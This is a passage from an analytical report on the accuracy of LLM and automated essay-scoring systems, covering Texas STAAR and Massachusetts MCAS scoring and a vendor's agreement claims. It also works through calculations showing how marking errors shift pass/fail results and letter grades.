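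Averages also change little when a model never gives a rare score. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o marked about 5,200 American school essays from 1 to 6. Its average for each demographic group was close to the human average, but it never gave a 6. According to its prompt, 0.61% of essays earned a 6, which would be about 32 essays here. If all 32 got a 4 instead, the overall average would fall by about 0.01.

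Bunching marks in the middle can lower one group's average and raise another's, even if the grader knows nothing about the students. Suppose an LLM halves every essay's distance from an overall average of 3. A group that deserves an average of 4 will get 3.5, and a group that deserves 2 will get 2.5. This may partly explain the results of a test by the exam organisation ETS. The Hechinger Report writes that GPT-4o marked down Asian American students more than any other group, and that it gave 3 top marks where people had given 732. Comparing groups within each score level helps separate this effect from bias against a group, although wide levels cause the problem seen with the TOEFL bands.

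### How to report the results

A useful report would separately give the spread across runs, the spread across prompts and the uncertainty due to the choice of students. For example, a hypothetical grader might have a QWK of 0.61, ranging from 0.59 to 0.62 over five runs and from 0.44 to 0.66 over four reasonable wordings of the prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.69 for the choice of students. Here QWK varies much more with the wording than between runs, so a school should test its own prompt before paying for repeated runs. The report should include results for every prompt the researchers tried, not only the best, and the share of scripts whose mark changed between runs, since the average can stay steady while many marks change.

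The interval for students needs some care when each student wrote several answers. One student's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one person contain less information than ten answers from ten people. The usual method, the bootstrap, takes four steps:

1. Draw students at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many students as the original.
2. Include all the answers of each student drawn, twice if the student came up twice.
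3. Calculate the metric on this sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing answers instead of students makes the interval too narrow. The variance is too small by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per student and ρ is the correlation between the grader's errors on one student's answers. With 100 students, ten answers each and an accuracy of 70%, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives an interval of about ±2.8 points. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the correct interval is about ±4.8 points. A model that scored four points above the constant grader could then be no more accurate than it.

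The difference is small for Walsh and Ivan's 545 answers, which came from 318 students, but it could be substantial for the 761 psychology essays from British universities, which came from only 125. To compare a model with the constant grader, researchers should score both on the same resampled students and report an interval for the difference between them. They should also report the number of students in each group and at each score level, because an accuracy of 20% on 15 low-band German essays is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%.

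## Exam systems and classroom tools in use

Most evidence from live exams is about automated scoring engines, which work differently from the LLM graders in the studies so far. Developers train an engine separately for each question to reproduce the marks that people have already given to answers. The engine does not use the rubric.

According to *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, a paper from Cambium Assessment, which runs the scoring engine in Texas, many modern scoring engines contain fine-tuned language models. The state's education agency told The Austin Chronicle that its engine is "not 'AI' such as ChatGPT". The engine combines two models, and the agency's technical report calls one of them "classical", which suggests that the other is newer. Whether or not the engine contains a language model, good results in Texas are evidence that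 training on thousands of marked answers works, but they don't show that a chatbot can grade well from a rubric.

### How Texas combines machines and people

Texas tests its students every year from third grade through high school on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023, a scoring engine has scored the written answers first. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes this procedure, and its *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives results for 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts.

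Some answers get a zero under fixed rules without anyone reading them, including essays of eight words or fewer and essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the passage or the instructions. People mark a random tenth of the answers, plus those that look unusual and those where the engine's confidence is low. These markers don't see the engine's score, and their own score is final. In spring 2024 people marked 28% of the answers and the engine alone scored the rest. People mark all the Spanish tests.

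The developers also retrain the engine during the exam period on the newest human marks, then rescore everything. The state told The Austin Chronicle that it hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million.

### The zeros

Essays are worth up to 10 points, 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. An essay that gets no points for ideas scores zero overall. About 35% of the 3.2 million essays in spring 2024 scored zero, based on the sum of the agency's counts. The fixed rules account for more than a quarter of these zeros.

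A grader that gave every essay a zero would therefore have matched the final score about 35% of the time. The table compares the engine with the best constant grader in each grade. It uses the random sample of essays that people also marked, which excludes the zeros assigned by fixed rules.

| Grade | Zeros for ideas, people | Zeros for ideas, engine | Exact matches, best constant grader | Exact matches, engine | Engine QWK |
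|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 59% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 24% | 18% | 24% | 49% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 47% | 38% | 47% | 54% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 33% | 27% | 33% | 52% | 0.88 |
| 7 | 21% | 20% | 21% | 54% | 0.90 |
| 8 | 22% | 19% | 22% | 54% | 0.90 |
| 9 | 32% | 28% | 32% | 59% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 23% | 21% | 23% | 50% | 0.87 |

In grade 5, the engine matched human graders on only about 7 more essays per 100 than it would have by giving every essay a zero. It still separated weak essays from strong ones (QWK 0.86), and its misses were usually by one point. The engine does much better on short answers. On one-point questions, where students rewrite a sentence or two, it matched human graders on 93% to 98% of answers, while giving every answer the same score would have matched 55% to 65%.

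Texas's computer-scored exams caused a dispute over the number of zeros. In the first round, in autumn 2023, roughly 8 in 10 written answers on the English II exam got a zero, according to the teachers' union Texas AFT. NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system* reports that school leaders saw a similar rise in zeros the following spring, and that the state education agency blamed a new rubric. EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024) explains that older versions of the test gave zeros only to blank or nonsensical answers, while the new rubric allows a zero for weak content.

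The 2024 data support the agency on this point. On the same essays, people gave a zero for ideas 28.5% of the time and the engine 24.6%, so sending all of these essays to people would have produced more zeros. The comparison can't show whether the rubric is too harsh, because the people were applying it too. It also doesn't cover zeros assigned by fixed rules. Those may well be right, but nobody knows how many are wrong unless people check a sample.

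The 2026 results look odder. About half of Texas third-graders got a zero on the essay and none got 9 or 10 points, according to Cave (2026), in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, a post for a teachers' association. In 2024 about 39% got a zero. The question was different, so the scores alone can't show whether the prompt, the rubric or the engine caused the change. The human marks on the random tenth could show this if the agency published them, as it did for 2024.

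### What rescoring can and can't show

Texas schools and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer, and they pay a fee if the score stays the same. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026. Bot Mutiny's summary of the same story, *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), reported that the computer had set 58% of the scores that went up and people had set the other 42%.

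The engine assigns about 72% of all scores. If schools had picked answers at random, and machine and human scores were equally likely to rise, it would have accounted for about 72% of the increases, rather than 58%. But schools don't pick at random, and people score the hardest answers to begin with. The two error rates can't be compared unless the state publishes how many requests concerned each kind of score.

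About one in five requests for a human re-mark led to a higher score. That is a large share, but some scores would have risen even if the first marker had also been human. In the 2024 sample, pairs of trained raters gave different marks for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays, depending on the grade. Schools also choose answers whose scores look too low, and a score of zero cannot be lowered.

The Austin Chronicle reports that scores rose on a third of the roughly 5,000 tests Dallas submitted in 2025, and that 38 Arlington campuses received higher scores, some by enough to change their letter grades. These increases matter partly because Texas can take over a district whose schools keep failing.

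In September 2026 Texas raised the ratings of 11 districts and campuses after a review, Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*. The affected answers were short typed entries, such as a number or a phrase, and an agency spokesman told The Texas Tribune that the engine had not scored any of them.

### The fault in Massachusetts

In 2025 Massachusetts found that its system had misscored about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the state's school tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed scores that didn't fit the essays in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. A district official re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another by two, and the third essay had received a zero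 out of seven when it deserved a six.

The state blamed a temporary technical issue that it did not specify. Its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state says it resolved the problem in early August, before families normally get full reports. The state also said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be an average of nearly ten per district. Perhaps most districts had one or two and a few had many.

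The system already had a human check. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and people also mark 10% of essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person. If the faulty essays were spread evenly, about 140 of them would have been among the roughly 75,000 essays marked twice. Even if all 140 scores were wrong, they would have lowered exact agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in a daily average.

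A random check of this size is good for finding an engine that is slightly wrong on every essay. Rare, large errors are better found by listing the essays with the widest gaps between the engine's score and the human score and having someone read them. An engine score of zero next to a human six would stand out at once, if the essay was in the sample.

Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the Lowell official who re-marked the essays, suggested that 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. It probably isn't enough to catch faults like this one, but raising the share to 20% would still leave four in five faulty essays unread.

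### A vendor's 98.3%

The evidence for the classroom tools that companies sell to teachers is much thinner. CoGrader, a company whose AI tool marks essays, announced in November 2026 that its STAAR grader had matched the official score exactly on 80.4% of 1,764 written answers and come within one point on 98.3% (EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, 2026). Teachers use the tool on practice work, not on the live exam.

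CoGrader's tool came within one point on 99.7% of STAAR short answers. These answers are worth one or two points, according to CoGrader's *STAAR TEKS Grading*, so giving every answer a 1 would do slightly better, coming within one point every time.

Essays are a better test because, according to CoGrader's *AI STAAR ECR Grader*, the tool marks them from 0 to 5. It came within one point on 96.0% of essays. The announcement doesn't give how many answers were of each kind, but its three percentages are consistent only if about 62% of the answers were short. The table estimates the result for a grader that always gives the same score, assuming that the essays are spread evenly over the six scores and that 96.0% refers to the total.

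| | Share of answers (estimate) | CoGrader, within one point | Constant grader, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 0–1 or 0–2 | 62% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Essays, 0–5 | 38% | 96.0% | about 50% |
| All answers | 100% | 98.3% | about 81% |

The headline figure therefore could not have fallen below about 81%, and all of the real achievement is in the essays. The 96% would have been an honest headline figure.

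A bigger problem is that CoGrader took the test answers from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials, and its tool uses the released scoring guides as examples when it marks. Unless the company removed each tested answer from the examples, the tool may have had the official score for an answer while marking it. The announcement doesn't mention any such step. CoGrader could easily rule this out by testing the tool on questions whose scoring guides it has never been given.

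The released answers also differ from typical student work. Texas educators choose the "anchor" answers in these materials because they clearly illustrate each score, and they agree on the scores together. Real answers include many borderline cases. The spread of scores differs too, since the sets contain examples at every score point while about a third of real essays get a zero. The 80.4% exact match rate on these answers could be higher or lower than the rate in a classroom, and I would bet on higher.

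CoGrader compares its 80.4% with the 63% to 75% exact agreement it reports for trained raters. That range is roughly right for essays and two-point answers, but in the state's 2024 data two raters matched 90% to 97% of the time on one-point answers. A fair comparison needs human and machine rates for the same mix of questions.

### Is one point the state's own standard?

Gil Flores, CoGrader's chief executive, defends the headline number by saying that the state's standard for two human raters is also to score within one point of each other. Flores says a fair test is whether the tool agrees with a trained rater about as often as a second rater would.

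The second half of this claim is sensible and is the idea behind the third-grader test on double-marked exams. The first half is true only for essays, which go to an expert if two raters' marks differ by more than one point on ideas or on conventions. Short answers go to an expert if the marks differ at all. Under the state's rule, exact agreement was therefore the relevant figure for about 62% of CoGrader's test.

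The one-point rule also has a narrower purpose than Flores gives it. The state uses it to decide when to pay for another reader, not whether its scoring engine is good enough, and applies it separately to each part of the essay, on scales of 0 to 3 and 0 to 2.

Other companies and researchers also quote adjacent agreement, partly because it is always the larger number. In a 2024 study that The Hechinger Report covered, ChatGPT came within one point of a human grader on 89% of one batch of essays but matched the human's score exactly on only about 40%, while two humans matched each other on about half. Always giving a 3 came within one mark on 85% of the American school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, so 89% may be barely better than giving every essay the same score. The two percentages come from different essays, but the number of essays at each score in the 2024 study would show whether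 this is true.

CoGrader also tells customers that modern grading programs agree with trained raters "about 80 to 95 percent of the time", citing research on e-rater, an older scoring engine from ETS. Those results can't support a claim about a different kind of program, and the range means little without a scoring scale or a definition of agreement.

### The testing industry's thresholds

Testing companies have stricter rules for accepting an engine. Texas uses thresholds that come mostly from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer:

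| What the state checks | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the final human score | at most 5.25 points below agreement between two people | no rule |
| QWK | at most 0.10 below the QWK between two people | at least 0.70 |
| Difference between average scores | at most 0.15 standard deviations | at most 0.15 standard deviations |

A constant grader fails these rules because its QWK is 0. All 24 Texas questions passed in the random sample. CoGrader's announcement gives neither a QWK nor a difference in averages, so readers can't tell from it whether the tool would pass.

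The thresholds are reasonable but not very demanding. On one third-grade question worth two points, the engine's average score was 0.91 and the human average was 0.81. The difference of 0.13 standard deviations is within the limit, but it adds about ten points for every 100 students. The rules for short answers are relative to human agreement, so an engine can pass because human raters agree poorly. On a fourth-grade question, two human raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.68, and the engine agreed with the final human score at 0.74. The engine passed, although the human figure would fail the 0.70 rule for essays.

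The test samples weren't ideal either. The developers had trained the engine on part of the random sample, about a quarter of the short answers and an eighth of the essays. They also ran a second test on answers the engine had not seen, but two raters had agreed on most of those, which presumably made them easier to mark. One tenth-grade question failed the second test, with the engine matching people 77% of the time and people matching each other 84%. In the full sample the gap was 4.6 points, just inside the limit. The two sets of results are close, so the overall picture doesn't change, but a test by an outside evaluator on new answers would be more convincing.

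The agency also checks the thresholds for groups of students, and nearly every question passed for every group. On ideas, the engine matched human scores exactly on 56% of essays by economically disadvantaged students and 51% of essays by White students. It probably doesn't mark poorer students better, since the QWKs for the two groups were almost the same (0.88 and 0.87). Its exact-match rate could be higher for disadvantaged students if more of their essays score zero, because those essays are easy to match.

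Every threshold here applies to an average over thousands of answers, so a system could pass all of them and still give a child in Lowell a zero for an answer that deserved a six. Texas will also need to retest its scoring system soon because, according to the policy group Texas 2036, the state is preparing to replace STAAR with a new test.

### Rules in England and the European Union

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said in an April 2024 policy paper that AI can't be the sole marker of a student's work in a regulated qualification, because Ofqual's rules require human judgement. It was more open to using AI to check human marking. An exam board therefore could not leave marking to a machine alone, as Texas does for 72% of its written answers, however high the QWK. It could have an LLM flag scripts where a human mark looks wrong, which would also avoid the worst outcome of an undetected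 machine error.

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban machine marking, but it classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education, including when the results steer a student's learning. That covers exam engines and, on a plain reading, many classroom graders. The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. I think a company would have a weak case for claiming this exemption if its tool drafts a score that the teacher can accept with one click.

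Providers of high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, design for human oversight, and declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify the metrics, so a company could declare 98.3% within one point and leave out the constant grader's 81%. Whether the duty helps schools will depend on the technical standards that define it. A useful standard would require providers to report the label counts, a constant grader's result and the agreement between two people grading the same work.

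These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Under that timetable, a school that buys a grading tool this winter probably wouldn't get the declaration with it and would have to ask for the numbers itself.

### How many teachers use AI to mark

Many teachers use AI, but fewer use it for marking. A Gallup survey with the Walton Family Foundation found that 60% of American public-school teachers had used an AI tool for work during the 2024–25 school year, mostly for tasks like preparing lessons. In the OECD's international survey of teachers, run in 2024 and published in October 2025, about a third of lower-secondary teachers had used AI in their work. About a quarter of those, or fewer than one in ten teachers overall, had used it to assess or mark. The share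 has probably grown since, as companies have added grading tools to the software that schools already use. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, notes that university learning platforms now advertise these tools as a built-in feature.

Companies' own figures are less reliable. CoGrader's November announcement gives more than 100,000 teachers, while its *AI STAAR SCR Grader* page gives "50,000+". One of the pages may be out of date, and neither specifies whether it counts people who signed up once or those who mark with the tool every week.

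Survey answers also don't measure accuracy. A teacher who says "I use AI to mark" might ask for a draft comment on one quiz or release a hundred scores without reading them. Teachers who say the scores look right usually haven't marked the same work blind, so they would rarely notice a score that is one level off. The teachers who check most carefully will also find the most mistakes, so complaints about a tool may partly reflect how closely its users check it.

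## Calculations: what error rates do to grades and pass marks

A teacher who releases a hundred LLM scores without checking them can't tell from an average error of 4 marks, or a QWK of 0.75, how many students got the wrong grade. The same error can make one student fail and leave another's grade unchanged. The number of wrong grades depends mostly on how many students are close to a grade boundary and on whether the LLM's errors cancel out over a course.

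### Two marks above the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 50 out of 100, and an LLM's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 marks and no bias. About two-thirds of its marks are then within 5 of what the student deserves, meaning the average mark that many competent markers would give. A student who deserves 52 fails if the LLM takes off more than 2 marks:

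probability of failing = Φ((50 − 52) / 5) = Φ(−0.4) = 0.34

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. So this student has a one in three chance of failing an exam they should pass.

If the LLM is also 3 marks too lenient on average, the same student gets 55 on average, and the risk of failing falls to 16%. But a student who deserves 48 gets 51 on average and passes 58% of the time. The table gives each student's chance of wrongly passing or failing.

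| Student deserves | One assignment, no bias | One assignment, bias +3 | Average of ten, no bias | Average of ten, bias +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 45 | 16% | 34% | under 1% | 10% |
| 48 | 34% | 58% | 10% | 74% |
| 52 | 34% | 16% | 10% | under 1% |
| 55 | 16% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 60 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A student who deserves 60 has little to fear from this grader, even on one assignment. The number of wrong results in a class therefore depends on how many students are near the boundary. If the LLM has no bias, adding up the risks for everyone above the pass mark gives a rule of thumb:

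students who wrongly fail ≈ 0.4 × standard deviation × students per mark near the boundary

If an unbiased grader's errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks, and four students are at each mark around the pass mark of 50, about 8 students wrongly fail and another 8 wrongly pass. If the grader also marks 3 points too high on average, about 3 wrongly fail and 15 wrongly pass. With 20 students at each mark instead of four, the unbiased grader gets about 80 results wrong instead of 16.

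### What a course averages out

Random errors partly cancel when a grade averages several assignments, because some are too high and others too low. Over ten independent assignments, the standard deviation of the average error is 5/√10, or 1.6 marks. The student who deserves 52 then fails only 10% of the time.

Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because the average of ten marks that are each 3 too high is also 3 too high. For the student who deserves 48, averaging raises the chance of an undeserved pass from 58% to 74%, since there is less noise to pull the average below 50. With enough assignments, nearly everyone who deserves more than 47 passes, so the school's pass mark has in effect dropped to 47.

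The 10% figure also assumes that the errors on one student's assignments are unrelated, which is optimistic for an LLM. A model that takes marks off for informal writing will do so every time the same student writes informally. Suppose a fifth of the error variance of 25 is lasting in this way:

variance of the average error = lasting part + changing part / number of assignments = 5 + 20/10 = 7

The risk for the student who deserves 52 is then 22% after ten assignments, and no number of assignments can bring it below 19%.

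Running the LLM several times on each assignment won't remove this lasting error. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the 761 British psychology essays, nearly all the error was lasting. When each model marked 165 essays five times, 87% to 99% of the essays stayed in the same degree band.

Combining different models also helped little. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

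### Grades for the weakest and strongest students

Bunching is a bias that changes with the quality of the work, so averaging doesn't remove it either. Corsi and colleagues found that the models' marks were, on average, only 1.7 too low for essays that people had marked 60 to 64, but 11.9 too low for essays with a First (70 or above) and 11.6 too high for essays below 50. Some of this comes from chance variation in the human marks, but if most of it is real, a student who deserves 74 on every essay would get about 62 and graduate with an upper second instead of a First.

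The obvious remedy is to correct the marks afterwards. Corsi and colleagues derived two corrections from a fifth of the essays and tested them on the rest.

| Correction to Claude's marks | Average error | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39 | 0.393 |
| Add 3.9 marks to every essay | 6.71 | 0.459 |
| Shift the marks and stretch them to match the human spread | 7.58 | 0.491 |

Adding a fixed number of marks improved both QWK and the average error. Stretching the marks raised QWK further, so a university that chose its correction by QWK would pick stretching, even though it left a larger average error than no correction.

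When an LLM bunches its marks in the middle of a short scale, its accuracy can still look very good. Suppose 200 students deserve marks from 1 to 5, with 10 students at 1, 40 at 2, 100 at 3, 40 at 4 and 10 at 5. The LLM never gives a 1 or a 5, but it gives exactly the right mark to 90% of the other 180 students and is never more than one level out. Its accuracy is 81% and its adjacent agreement is 100%, yet all ten students who deserve a 1 get a 2, and all ten who deserve a 5 get a 4.

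Over ten assignments, a typical student in the middle gets one wrong mark, which moves their average by 0.1 of a level. A student who always deserves a 1 gets ten wrong marks, all in the same direction, so their average ends up a full level too high. The 20 students at the ends are a tenth of the class but receive 200 of the 380 wrong marks. The higher marks can harm struggling students, because if the school offers extra teaching to those with a 1, none of them will get it.

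### More grades mean more boundaries

Marking errors change letter grades more often than pass/fail results because letter grades have more boundaries, so almost every student is near one. Suppose the same unbiased grader's errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks, and students' marks are evenly spread within each grade. If grades are 20 marks wide, 80% of students get the right one. That share falls to 61% for grades 10 marks wide and 37% for grades 5 marks wide. A bias of +3 marks lowers the share for 10-mark grades from 61% to 55%.

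So an LLM can be close to a teacher's marks and still agree poorly on grades. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) cites a test by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5 came within 10% of the teacher's score on 70% of gradings. Agreement on letter grades was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but grade boundaries still have this effect.

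Even rare errors can change grades. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, a 2026 paper on handwritten answers, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 61 exams. The model wrongly withheld credit at 14 of 3,141 answer positions, fewer than one in 200. The automated marking lowered three students' grades and raised four, so 11% of grades changed. With a plainer prompt, it lowered 12 students' grades and raised none.

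The paper treats withholding deserved credit as the harmful error and giving undeserved credit as lenient at worst. That makes sense if the goal is to avoid complaints, but on an exam that licenses people to give injections, wrongly passing someone could do far more harm than wrongly failing them.

### Harsh and lenient graders in recent tests

AlGhamdi's own study is close to the worked example. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, marked a handwritten computer graphics exam worth 20 marks at a Saudi university. On 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked, the correlation was 0.97, the average error was 0.85 marks and the bias was +0.68 marks, equivalent to +3.4 on a 100-mark scale.

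If the errors are roughly normal, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 marks. With a pass mark of 10, a student who deserves 9.5 would pass 59% of the time, while one who deserves 10.5 would fail 7% of the time. Subtracting the bias would make both risks about 27%. AlGhamdi concludes that the system isn't ready to replace the instructor in borderline cases, which seems right despite the correlation of 0.97. Twenty papers and one human marker are too few to estimate the bias precisely.

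Harsh grading has the opposite effect. AlGhamdi reports that Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk found in 2024 that GPT-4's marks on 252 thermodynamics exams had a precision of about 0.95 for passing students and a recall of about 0.50. Nearly all the students GPT-4 passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to.

Newer models can be even harsher. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, a November 2026 paper, compares the marks out of 100 that LLMs and teaching assistants gave to up to 56 student projects. The table shows four of the paper's seven graders.

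| Grader | Average error | Bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |

A project that earned 85 from a teaching assistant would get about 44 from Opus 5.5 and fail. Yet Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of all seven graders, so it may be the best choice if its scores are corrected for harshness. Haiku 4.5 had the smallest bias but the worst correlation.

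The graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report on whether the code ran, so the set-up may explain some of the harshness. Any correction also applies only to the prompt it was calculated for. The strict wording that Habibullah and colleagues tested made some models go from giving usable marks to giving everyone zero.

Harshness also adds up within a single exam. *Beyond Grading Accuracy*, a 2026 study of 92 software design diagrams, tested open models on marking 40 criteria worth up to a point each. The best model, GLM 4.7, agreed with the teaching assistants on 88.6% of criteria, and its totals were off by 3.22 points on average. The paper attributes the model's good totals to errors that cancel out.

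Most of the errors don't seem to cancel. An agreement of 88.6% leaves about 4.6 wrong criteria per diagram, so the total could be off by at most 4.6 points, if all the errors went the same way. The average error was 3.22 points, so cancelling removed no more than about 30% of those 4.6 points. GLM 4.7 was too harsh by 0.045 points per criterion, or 1.8 points over the whole diagram. Qwen3-80B, the harshest model, was too harsh by 3.5 points per diagram.

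### Semester averages in an astronomy course

Few studies compare LLM and human marks over a whole course. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (Ting and O'Briain, 2025), two models marked four homework assignments by ten students in a final-year astronomy course at Ohio State University. Human graders gave the official grades. Ting and O'Briain compared each student's average over the four assignments, because that average determines the letter grade.

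Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averages had an R² of 0.83 with the human averages, meaning that a straight-line fit explains 83% of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's R² was 0.63. Both models graded more strictly than the humans. After a correction for this, students would generally have received the same letter grades.

With ten students, the 95% interval for Claude's 0.83 is about 0.44 to 0.96, too wide to show that Claude was better than Gemini. Ting and O'Briain also fitted the correction to the same ten students whose grades they then compared. A fairer test would fit the correction to one year's students and apply it to the next year's.

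Claude spread students' marks further apart than the human graders did, rather than bunching them. For every mark between two students' human averages, Claude's averages differed by about 1.6, so weaker students lost the most. But the human graders, who were senior undergraduates, may have been too generous. Ting and O'Briain compared the deductions question by question and found that Claude often caught real mistakes the human graders had missed, such as errors in matrix calculations. If the human marks were too generous, adjusting Claude's marks to match them would leave those mistakes unpenalised again.

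### Estimates of what a student has mastered

Some teaching software uses marks to decide what a student should practise next. In *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp that mainly serves students in Africa. They fed different graders' marks into Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a method that, after every answer, updates the probability that a student knows a skill.

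The probability that the student knows the skill starts at 0.40. A correct answer multiplies the odds by 2.34, and a wrong answer divides them by 2.34. After each answer, the method adds 5% of the gap between the probability and 1, to allow for learning along the way. Three correct answers raise the probability to 0.63, then 0.81, then 0.91, and the student counts as having mastered the lesson once the probability passes 0.90. If the grader wrongly rejects the third answer, the probability drops to 0.66, and the student needs two more correct answers to reach mastery.

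Simple string matching, which accepts only answers that match the expected text, misjudged the number of mastered lessons for 165 of 2,388 students (6.9%), compared with 61 (2.6%) for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. The abstract attributes the 6.9% to Rori's existing grader, which was already right 98.7% of the time, but the paper's method section compares GPT-4o with string matching, the weakest grader tested. The result shows that poor marking distorts mastery estimates, but not that raising accuracy by one percentage point would more than halve the misjudgements.

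The errors also fell repeatedly on the same students, because string matching rejected correct answers in an unexpected format and some students were slow to learn the format. One student appeared to have mastered no lessons but, according to the human marks, had mastered every lesson they completed. Another left two lessons unfinished after the software rejected correct answers.

### How often people give the right grade

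All these comparisons treat the human grade as correct. Ofqual has tested this assumption in England. Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marking events, nearly all from the 2017 exams, to estimate the probability that a student receives the "definitive" grade, meaning the grade that senior examiners' marks would produce.

They apply the calculation from the start of this section to a whole qualification. They measure the average and variance of examiners' errors on each question, add these up over all the questions, and calculate the chance that the total mark stays within the same grade. Then they average this chance over the marks that students actually got.

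| Exam | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| A mathematics qualification, 2017 | 96% |
| An English language and literature qualification, 2017 | 52% |
| Single papers in physics, Spanish and French, earlier data | over 85% |
| Single papers in history, earlier data | just over 62% |
| Single papers in English literature, earlier data | about 50% |

The first two rows are the highest and lowest figures for whole qualifications. The other rows come from Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*, which covers an earlier Ofqual report. Whole qualifications are graded more reliably than their separate papers because errors partly cancel and each grade covers more marks. In every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95%.

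According to Sherwood's *Exam marking consistency*, Ofqual has published these figures for 14 subjects only once, in November 2018. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, concludes from them that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. Some answers have more than one legitimate mark, so it is fairer to say that about a quarter of grades would change if a senior examiner had marked the work.

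Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found an error in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they checked after the summer 2025 exams. This number is less useful because schools ask for reviews when they suspect a mistake, and many of these errors were probably too small to change a grade.

The 52% for English can't be compared directly with the 35% to 63% of psychology essays on which the LLMs matched the human degree band, because the 52% is for a whole qualification and the LLM results are for single essays on a scale with different grades. Rhead and colleagues also assume that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable in England, where different examiners usually mark different questions from the same script. An LLM that marks the whole script may make the same mistake on every question, so its errors would cancel out less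 when an exam board adds up the marks.

### Which number for which use

More error is acceptable in practice marks than in marks that decide a grade, because a student can question a practice mark and try again. Williamson (2026) makes the same distinction for exam boards in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual. The evidence needs to be stronger when the stakes are higher and when the AI has more influence on the result.

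Even when grading is only for practice, a correct score can come with a bad explanation. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a 2025 study of feedback on statistics exams, found eight comments that confused ordinal variables with purely nominal ones. In another case, the model invented birds and fish in a question about dogs and cats, an error students would probably notice. The paper predicts that convincing but wrong explanations will do more lasting harm, which is plausible but is an assumption about learning, not a measured effect. Metrics that compare scores would not detect either kind of error.

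| Use of the marks | What can go wrong | Number to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft | Students believe a wrong explanation | Share of comments that a teacher finds correct |
| Finding students who need help | The weakest students get a middling mark | Recall and precision at the lowest levels |
| Prizes and ranked places | The best students end up in the wrong order | Rank correlation and recall at the top level |
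| Course averages | Leniency and bunching persist | Signed error, overall and at each level |
| Pass or fail | Students end up on the wrong side of the boundary | Wrong passes and wrong fails, counted separately |

Schools can get the last row by converting the LLM and human marks on the same scripts into passes and fails and counting the differences. But a test of 100 scripts may include only a few near the pass mark, so the count could easily be zero by luck. In that case it is better to estimate the number from the bias, the standard deviation of the errors and the number of students near the pass mark in a full year group.

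## Tests of selective review: how much marking is left for teachers

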